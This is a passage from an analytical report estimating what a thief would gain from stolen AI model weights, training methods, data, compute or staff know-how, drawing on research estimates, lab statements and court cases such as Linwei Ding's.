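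*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low.

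By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains in an interview published on November 29. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build their successors.

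These statements may both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Agents could have helped it finish and release variants of a model faster without speeding up the research behind the whole generation. Google also had different reasons for making the two statements, since finding no acceleration in a safety report reassures readers, while an interview about a run of new products is a chance to impress them.

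OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all observed laboratories at work, without running a controlled experiment in which researchers did randomly chosen tasks with agents and the rest without. This makes it hard to separate the effect of agents from everything else that changed. OpenAI says, for example, that its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but also that they had much more compute than in 2025.

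### When experiments are the bottleneck

Agents can speed up a researcher's work without speeding up the research by the same amount, because some of the time goes into waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a model makes a share s of it k times as fast. That share now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the speed of the whole project is

speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

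Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed can't exceed 1 / (1 − s). OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and that compute is another limit.

The table shows how much a stolen model would speed up two hypothetical laboratories with 100 researchers each. One has 50,000 chips, so experiments start promptly and take up only 20% of a project's time. The other has 1,000 chips, and its researchers spend 70% of the time waiting for results. These shares are assumptions, chosen to show the effect of compute.

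| | Laboratory with 50,000 chips | Laboratory with 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time the model can shorten (s) | 80% | 30% |
| Speed if the model doubles the pace of that work (k = 2) | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Speed if k = 5 | 2.78 | 1.32 |
| Speed if the work took no time at all | 5.00 | 1.43 |
| Speed if k = 5 and the model takes 200 chips from experiments | 2.77 | 1.07 |

At the first laboratory, k = 2 gives about the same acceleration as METR's figures imply AI provides at Anthropic, so k = 5 is a guess about a considerably better model.

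The last row allows for the chips that run the stolen model. For each researcher at OpenAI, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. For 100 researchers, that is 190 agents working around the clock. A model the size of Kimi K3 could run that many on 16 to 32 chips if the prompts were short, but research agents often read long files, which takes more chips. OpenAI's spending suggests a much higher number. At $2,400 per researcher per day, 100 researchers would use $240,000 a day, enough to rent 2,500 chips at $4 an hour, though the spending is at list prices, which include the developer's margin. The 200 chips in the table are a rough guess between these two estimates.

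The model needs 200 chips, a fifth of the small laboratory's total, so every experiment takes 1.25 times as long. This cancels most of the benefit of faster coding. If the model needed more than about 255 chips, it would slow the laboratory down. AI laboratories usually have other uses for their chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, about 85% of the computing capacity freed in the training work it analysed went to other models.

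The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a good agent can also prevent wasted experiments. It can find a mistake in the code before a run starts or stop a run that is clearly failing. If the small laboratory could reach the same conclusions with a fifth fewer experiments, it would make up for the 200 chips and return to a speed of 1.32. But the formula also assumes people and chips take turns. If researchers already have enough other work to keep the chips constantly busy, faster coding only makes the queue for the chips longer.

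### What an unreleased model would add

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using a model called GPT-8 internally and that it makes AI research five times as fast. Banerjee argues that thieves could use the model to speed up their own research fivefold, and that a lagging country could then overtake the leader much more easily. Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing such a model, and perhaps much less in stealing an unreleased one that doesn't help with research.

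But the fivefold gain depends on the laboratory as well as the model. OpenAI could reach it if the model made 90% of the work nine times as fast, since 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 9) = 5. In the laboratory with 1,000 chips, the same model could speed up only 30% of the work, so research would be 1.36 times as fast, or 1.10 times as fast if the laboratory took 200 chips from experiments. A thief would need computing power similar to the developer's to get a similar gain.

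The thief would also have other models to choose from. Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling a stolen model, because chips are scarce and good open-weight models are available. Both reasons apply to research as well. Suppose the best free model makes research labour three times as fast and the stolen one makes it five times as fast. With the free model, the large laboratory would already work 2.14 times as fast as it would without AI. The stolen model would raise that to 2.78 times, a 30% increase. Over six months, the laboratory would gain a little less than two extra months of progress from the theft.

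The small laboratory might do better to rent a weaker model that runs on someone else's chips. With k = 3 and all 1,000 of its chips free for experiments, its speed would be 1.25, compared with 1.07 if it ran the stolen model on those chips. At OpenAI's level of use and list prices, however, renting the model would cost two and a half times as much as renting all 1,000 chips, so this option best suits a laboratory that has money but can't get more chips. The laboratory would also have to show its research to the model's provider, which could cut off its access.

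Banerjee's argument is stronger if an unreleased model is far ahead of everything on sale. In OpenAI's figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so a lead of several months could matter. A laboratory that is catching up may also have more work that suits agents, because others have already shown which results are possible. Reproducing a known result is a better-defined task than finding a new one, and METR measured the acceleration on well-defined tasks.

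A model with good research ideas would help far more than one that only worked faster. If it found a method that halved the computing needed for every experiment, the small laboratory's speed would rise from 1.07 to about 2, even with 200 chips set aside to run the model. A thief short of chips would gain more from such a method than from unlimited programming help.

Early signs suggest that models can contribute such ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

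## What would a stolen recipe, dataset or supply of compute be worth instead?

A thief who wants better methods could steal the developer's own instead of waiting for a stolen model to invent them. The thief could also steal the developer's training data, but its computing power is much harder to take. The table compares these assets with the weights.

| Asset | What it saves | What else the holder needs | Generations of models it serves | How long it stays scarce |
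| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The cost of developing one model | Chips and engineers to run it | One, plus any models trained from it | Until others have a model as good |
| Recipe | Failed experiments, and part of the compute for every new run | Compute, data and a capable team | Often several | Weeks to years, until rivals find the same methods or better ones |
| Pretraining text | Collecting, filtering and licensing | Compute and a recipe | Several | Not long for public text, longer for private text |
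| Human feedback and task environments | Experts' pay and engineering work | A model to train, compute, and software to run the tasks | One or two | Months, since similar material is on sale |
| Compute | Money, or waiting for chips | Everything else in the table except the weights | Several, if access lasts | As long as chips are in short supply |

### How small a recipe is

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) compares how much data a thief would have to move to steal research findings or model weights. Dean assumes that the most useful findings from a month of research fit into 10 kilobytes of plain text, and counts the loss of one kilobyte, about 170 words, as a successful theft. The weights take up about two terabytes. Dean puts the difference at around a million times, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte.

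A complete recipe takes up more space. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up two megabytes, a millionth the size of the weights. Even that much code leaves out much of what its developers know.

A method's size is a poor guide to its value. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party, according to participants in RAND's workshop. A method's value to a thief depends more on two properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the method works with other models, chips and tasks. A way of filtering web pages is useful to any laboratory, but a trick for speeding up Google's chips helps only those who have them. A stolen method's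 shelf life ends when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently.

### What a year of better methods is worth

Researchers express the value of better methods as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A method that lets a laboratory reach the same performance with half the compute has an efficiency gain of 2, so 10,000 chips can do the work of 20,000.

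Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast this gain had grown, using about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, and estimated the rates that best fitted the models' results. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3 down to 1.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

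Later estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, by following the models that made the best use of their compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that of three well-known figures near threefold, two describe the cost of training and the other describes the cost of running a model.

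Suppose the leading laboratory has 100 units of compute for its next model, while a rival has 10 units and methods that are a year old. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader's 100 units do as much as 300 would with the rival's methods. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A rival with 1/F of the leader's effective compute is therefore log F / log 15 years behind.

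| What the rival obtains | Effective compute | Distance behind the leader's 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 15 months |
| The leader's methods | 30 | 10 months |
| Ten times as many chips | 100 | 5 months |
| Both | 300 | None |

A year of methods is worth five months to this rival, the same as tripling its chips. If methods improve by only 2.1 times a year, the theft is worth a little under four months, and if they improve tenfold, seven months. (The rival with equal methods is 10 months behind here, and not 17 as in the earlier example of a thief with a tenth of the compute, because that example assumed that methods stood still.)

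A rival that stole the leader's weights would close the whole gap on the day of the theft and stay level until the leader had something newer. Stolen methods would help the rival only with its next models.

The example counts only the compute for the final training run, which is a small part of the cost of research. In 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of that, or about $480 million. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A full recipe, with a record of what failed, could save a laboratory some of the remaining spending, but probably not most of it. Z.ai and MiniMax could already learn from much published work, and they still used more than three-quarters of their research compute outside final runs.

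### Why large laboratories gain more

At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers with and without individual improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

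The explanation seems to be that some methods help more as models grow. When the team trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the transformer's advantage increased with compute. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the trend gives these gains:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7 times from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data
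- 2.6 times from everything else in the calculation

Together, the methods give a gain of about 3,400 times over the whole period, or 2.1 times a year. The two methods that depend on size account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over the same period might be only 20 times.

The team's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI is therefore wary of the extrapolation, but considers the argument about size plausible.

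If the result is right, our imaginary rival would gain less than threefold from the leader's methods, because it trains with a tenth of the compute. The shortfall might be modest, since a tenth of a frontier run is still far more compute than the models in these experiments used. The result also suggests that most secrets are worth little on their own. The two methods behind most of the measured progress are public, and a thief would need an equally important secret to gain as much.

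A smaller laboratory has a strong reason to want such a secret. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefit depends on scale may look unimpressive in small experiments. A laboratory that can't afford large experiments might never discover the method, and could learn of it only from someone who had paid to run them.

### Are secrets worth a tenfold larger cluster?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claimed that stealing American laboratories' secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He argued that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, which amounts to tenfold in two years. By other estimates, a tenfold improvement would take 2.2 years at the rate Ho and colleagues found, 3.1 years at 2.1-fold a year, and one year at Epoch AI's estimate of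 tenfold a year.

So far the leads have been shorter than Aschenbrenner expected. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute, so Aschenbrenner's figure does fit this one secret for a few months.

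Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results also make a two-year lead in methods hard to believe. They don't rule it out, because a company that distils American models can get good results without knowing the methods behind them.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested the value of company secrets more directly. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with training compute, release date and developer. They defined a company's "secret sauce" as how much higher its models consistently scored than their compute and release date predicted.

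Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. But Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of this advantage, so a thief who took only the methods would not get all of it. The advantage matters most for small models. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, mainly because the compute behind the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Even within one company, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others, which suggests that having a good recipe doesn't guarantee a good result.

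These data end before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, where secrets may matter more. Still, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a laboratory six months to a year behind in methods would gain a factor of about 1.7 to 2.8. Tenfold looks too high as a general rule for a strong rival. A larger cluster would also let that rival run more experiments and serve more customers. Better training methods help with both only indirectly.

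### What stolen data would save

The first kind of data a developer needs is text for pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, and replacing the recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so a thief could expect a stolen text collection to work with the thief's own methods.

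It might be easier to steal the filter than the text. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, some 25 times as much as Kimi K3's weights, while the program that selected them is small. Most of the newer collections that Patel and Han used were different selections from the same archive of web pages, which anyone can download. But their models were very small, and they suspect that large models gain less from careful selection, because mediocre text doesn't harm them and strict filtering leaves too little to train on. They also cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error, in which case a good filter won't stay secret for long.

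Post-training data, such as experts' ratings and the task environments used in reinforcement learning, cost far more per item. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Mercor, an American company that hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers (茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*). That total was 70% more than a year earlier.

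Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China a record of how a person used an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone doing a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost about $1.5 million to $4.4 million. A large laboratory could buy these records, so stealing them would only save it money.

Chinese laboratories already buy training data from American companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate by Forbes that the six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win more Chinese customers. Tasks that a developer built for itself are scarcer, and a thief who took them would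 also benefit from the developer's checking, which can be very valuable. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test after a review of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

Thieves have already taken data from this industry. Mercor had a four-terabyte breach in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. If the stolen data included training tasks, those tasks will lose value as models improve. A model learns little from reinforcement learning on a task it already solves every time, and ratings of an old model's answers are of little use for correcting a new model's mistakes. Ordinary text keeps its value longer, since the next model can learn from the same books.

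### Compute has to be bought, rented, smuggled or hijacked

Copying a file leaves the owner with the original, but a chip can do only one job at a time. A thief who uses someone else's chips takes computing time away from the owner, who may notice and cut the thief off.

Hijacked machines could run a stolen model for a while. Training is harder because it needs thousands of chips with fast links between them for weeks or months, and few owners would fail to notice that much use. Smugglers can get chips past export controls, but the buyer must then find a building, electricity and replacements for chips that fail. Buying and renting are the main options for a company that needs a lot of compute.

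OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Stolen data or methods could replace at most part of that spending, since much of the compute is used to serve customers.

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that American rules did not allow them to buy. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap and that an American agency was investigating it by August. A new rule took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

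As an immediate result, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $4 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year. If they ran at a quarter of their theoretical speed, they could pretrain a model of K3's size on 50 trillion tokens about twice in that time. But final training runs take only a small share of a laboratory's research compute, so once experiments are included, the same chips might support much less than one new generation of model.

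The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to compute. This is a forecast, and a company hoping for looser rules might exaggerate the damage. If the time between releases depends only on compute, a doubling implies that Moonshot gets about half of its compute remotely.

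If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a laboratory that lost half its training compute could roughly make up for it by stealing methods eight months ahead of its own. But it might well have found equivalent methods itself eight months later, and it would then need to steal newer ones to keep the same pace.

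## Which skills and systems stay with the developer?

A laboratory that steals better methods still needs people who can make them work. Much of what a developer's staff know about training models is tacit knowledge, which people and teams gain through practice and have not written down or cannot write down.

### Choosing experiments and judging data

No developer can afford to test every idea at full size, so researchers try ideas in small training runs and predict from the results what would happen in a large one. But the method that wins in the small runs may lose in the large one. Suppose that two methods, X and Y, leave the following prediction errors when a laboratory trains with compute C, counting only the part of the error that more compute can remove:

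X: 1.00 × C^(−0.050)

Y: 1.05 × C^(−0.055)

| Compute | Error with X | Error with Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (experiment) | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 (experiment) | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| 100 (experiment) | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| 1,000,000 (final run) | 0.501 | 0.491 |

Suppose a team compares two training methods, X and Y, in three increasingly large experiments before a final run. All three experiments favour X, yet in the final run Y does as well as X would with 50% more compute. Such reversals probably happen, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help more as models grow. An experienced researcher would notice that Y's disadvantage shrinks from 5% to less than 3% across the experiments, and would then have to decide whether to believe the trend. Two runs of the same method can differ by chance, and Y may look bad only because the team used a learning rate that suits X. Formulas for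 such trends are public, but designing a fair comparison and knowing when to distrust a trend take experience, which people gain mostly by watching earlier predictions fail.

Judging data also takes experience. A filter that favours text resembling an encyclopedia might raise a model's scores on factual questions but remove the informal explanations from which it learns to help beginners. A researcher who reads a few hundred of the rejected documents may notice this before it shows up in any test. If the researcher writes that judgement down as criteria or trains a small model to apply it, a thief can copy the result. But having a filter for web pages doesn't give the thief the experience to judge the next kind of data, such as records of agents using software.

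### Keeping thousands of chips working together

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips stopped 466 times during 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of the unexpected stops. Even so, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

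To achieve that, Meta could lose no more than 17 minutes per interruption on average. In that time its staff and software had to find the fault, replace the machine, reload the last checkpoint and repeat any work done since. If chips failed at the same rate in a run on 100,000 of them, the run would stop unexpectedly about every 30 minutes, and losing 17 minutes each time would waste more than half of the run's time. A recovery routine that works well on one cluster may therefore be too slow for a larger one.

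That estimate may be too pessimistic. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta showing that failures came an average of 7.9 hours apart in a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours apart in the Llama 3 run. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 run would have failed about every half hour. Newer GPUs and better operation may each explain part of the difference.

Chips that slow down without failing can also delay training severely, because the chips exchange results at every step and thousands of them may have to wait for the slowest. *TrainMover* cites a study in which competing background tasks and network faults slowed training by about 35% on average. Meta's engineers saw training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. They also had to cope with tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use at once.

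*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives more recent figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. With a system called ByteRobust, it kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time. The system detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in the same period. Those totals probably include other training jobs too, because a run that failed every three minutes could hardly have been productive 97% of the time. With an earlier system, ByteDance trained a model on 12,288 GPUs at 55% of their theoretical speed. A newcomer that reached only 25% would need more than twice as many GPUs to finish in the same time.

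### Diagnosing a loss spike

Implicit failures are harder to deal with because the run continues. ByteRobust looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient size, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the fault has already been corrupting the training by the time the jump appears.

A sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike, can have many causes, including a batch of garbled text, a learning rate that is too high, a value too large for the number format, and a chip that makes arithmetic errors without reporting them. The remedy depends on the cause. To find it, engineers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the same batches on different machines. If the spike comes back, they will suspect the data or the settings; if it doesn't, they will suspect the original machines. But the test ties up thousands of expensive chips, and it can mislead, because small differences in the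 order of the calculations may make a spike disappear. Engineers who have seen many spikes have a better idea of what to check first and which spikes will pass on their own.

Some of this experience is public. In 2022 Meta published a logbook from the training run of its OPT-175B model, in which staff recorded machine failures, restarts and jumps in the loss. They often dealt with the jumps by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Complete logbooks like this are rare, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of much smaller models from a publicly funded Spanish project.

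### The experiments behind a finished model

A finished model also doesn't show how many experiments its developer ran first. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The remaining $4.5 billion or so included spending on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's total research compute spending was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

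DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 also covers only the final training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The same chips can serve customers and train other models, so that total isn't the cost of V3 alone.

A company that follows the leaders can skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu note that it can learn from publications, rumours and the leading models' outputs, or from knowing that something is possible. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Excluding final training runs, they spent about $109 million and $189 million, or 2% to 4% of OpenAI's equivalent spending. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was ahead of both companies and worked on many more things.

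If followers could copy nearly everything, though, final runs should take up most of their research compute, but at MiniMax and Z.ai they took up less than a quarter. MiniMax's share was the higher of the two, but it falls to about Z.ai's level without the company's video models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. Part of the spending on experiments is also wasted, since chips sit idle between runs and jobs fail. But some of it presumably went to learning how the leaders' methods behave on the followers' own data and chips.

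### What Linwei Ding's documents were worth

A criminal case in California gives some idea of how far documents can replace experience. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of the company's trade secrets between 2022 and 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's TPU and GPU systems, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

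In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

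The two sides disagreed about how much the documents would have helped. A prosecutor told the jury that they let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that Google took more than ten years to build (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it, The Wire China reported. Each side chose its own experts, but both claims may be partly right, because a company could save years of design work and still be unable to complete the system. The verdict doesn't settle the matter, because the jury had to decide whether the information was secret and valuable, which is a much lower bar than whether it was enough to replicate the system.

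The reactions of people who considered hiring or funding Ding are more informative, since they had their own money at stake. The Wire China quotes a recruiter's message about one Chinese employer, which worried that a Google employee might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were mostly self-developed and highly integrated. An investment firm turned down an early proposal because it left out many technical points, and asked for more detail on how to carry it out. Ding's later sales pitch relied heavily on experience. On one slide, Ding claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. The number isn't believable, and building such a platform takes a large team. But Ding evidently expected investors to pay for a person who had done the work, and a well-known startup incubator did invest.

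No one found out whether Ding's company could have built the machine. It had two full-time employees, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). A large company might have gained much more from the same documents.

### Hiring as a legal way to get know-how

A rival can often hire the people instead of stealing the files. The Deep View, a newsletter, mentions a $1.5 billion offer from Meta to a single researcher in 2025. That second-hand figure would be about 19 times the estimated compute cost of training GPT-4. A Chinese startup made Ding a much smaller offer, a base salary of about $14,000 a month to become its chief technology officer. Pay is an imprecise measure of know-how, because an employer may also be paying for new ideas, for help with recruiting, or to weaken a competitor.

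Elon Musk's company xAI has tried to stop know-how from leaving with its staff. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had resigned. The complaint alleged that Li had admitted in writing to stealing trade secrets about xAI's Grok models to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says Li never worked there.

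In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of seeking the secrets. The suit eventually focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood well. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, then dismissed it permanently in June. She ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

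Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar distinction when Apple sued OpenAI over hardware secrets. He said that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but using confidential documents they brought with them would be a problem (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)). Ding had made the same distinction when a business partner asked about confidentiality, replying that it covered Google's documents but not a former employee's knowledge.

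### How quickly newcomers catch up

Some new companies have reached the frontier in only two or three years, which suggests that tacit knowledge is not a high barrier. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 it had released Grok 4, whose secrets it later accused OpenAI of wanting. DeepSeek and Moonshot were also founded in 2023. Some of the most important ideas, such as the transformer, are also short enough to explain in a conversation.

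But these companies had a head start. Musk recruited xAI's founding team from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already ran large clusters of AI chips. Their success shows that know-how moves quickly when experienced people move, not that a team can do without it. Looking only at these companies also leaves out the many startups that set out to train frontier models and never got close.

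Software has made the basic skills easier to acquire. The Salamandra team trained its models with a ready-made Nvidia framework on a new cluster not yet in regular service. Someone had to restart the job by hand after every crash, yet *Salamandra Technical Report* says that hardware failures only slightly lengthened the training. The two finished models took 36 and 49 days, and the team expected the largest, with 40 billion parameters, to take about 215. A competent team can evidently train an ordinary model without having done it many times. A frontier run is harder, in large part because it needs far more chips.

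Coding agents now also do some of the work that relies on experience. OpenAI's agents complete most of the run-monitoring tasks that researchers give them, so a thief with a strong model could use it to watch for loss spikes around the clock. However, OpenAI's agents work with the company's own tools and can draw on its records of earlier runs, whereas a thief's agents would start on a new cluster without those records.

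How much a thief lacks depends on which parts of the work fit into an explanation.

| Work | What a document or conversation can convey | What takes practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting large runs | The formula, and which methods worked at full size | Designing fair tests and knowing when a trend will break |
| Judging data | Filters and written criteria | Noticing faults that no test measures |
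| Running a large cluster | The network's design and the recovery software | Recovering many times a day, with several teams working together |
| Diagnosing loss spikes | Common causes and remedies | Finding the right cause quickly on unfamiliar machines |

An established laboratory already has most of the skills in the last column, so it would gain most from the short ideas. A single well-informed recruit might supply several of these. Practised routines are harder to transfer because they depend on a particular team and its machines. Someone who has only worked with Google's recovery software, for example, may be of little help when another company's cluster fails. A new laboratory would have to develop these routines on its own chips and pay for the failed runs, or hire a group of people who have already worked together on a large cluster.

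## How much of a frontier AI product lies outside the weights?

A thief who doesn't plan to train a new model doesn't need most of the developer's training skills. But products like ChatGPT and Claude Code combine models with other software, services and staff, and a thief who wants a comparable product has to rebuild or replace these.

### The parts of an AI product

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A router may first decide which model gets the request, since a cheaper model can handle easy requests. Safety classifiers check the text for signs of misuse. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, then builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the customer's message. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents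 to the conversation and calls the model again. This may happen dozens of times before the work is finished, and if the conversation gets too long for the model, the harness shortens it.

| Part | What a thief would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Harness | Download a free one or steal the developer's |
| Tools and web search | Connect existing programs and buy access to a search engine |
| Memory | Save notes in files and add the relevant ones to the prompt |
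| Routing | Send easy requests to a small open-weight model, or use the stolen model for everything and pay more |
| Safety classifiers | Nothing, since a thief doesn't want them |
| Customer data | Collect records of good and bad answers from the thief's own users |
| Sales and support | Build both, but only to attract paying customers |
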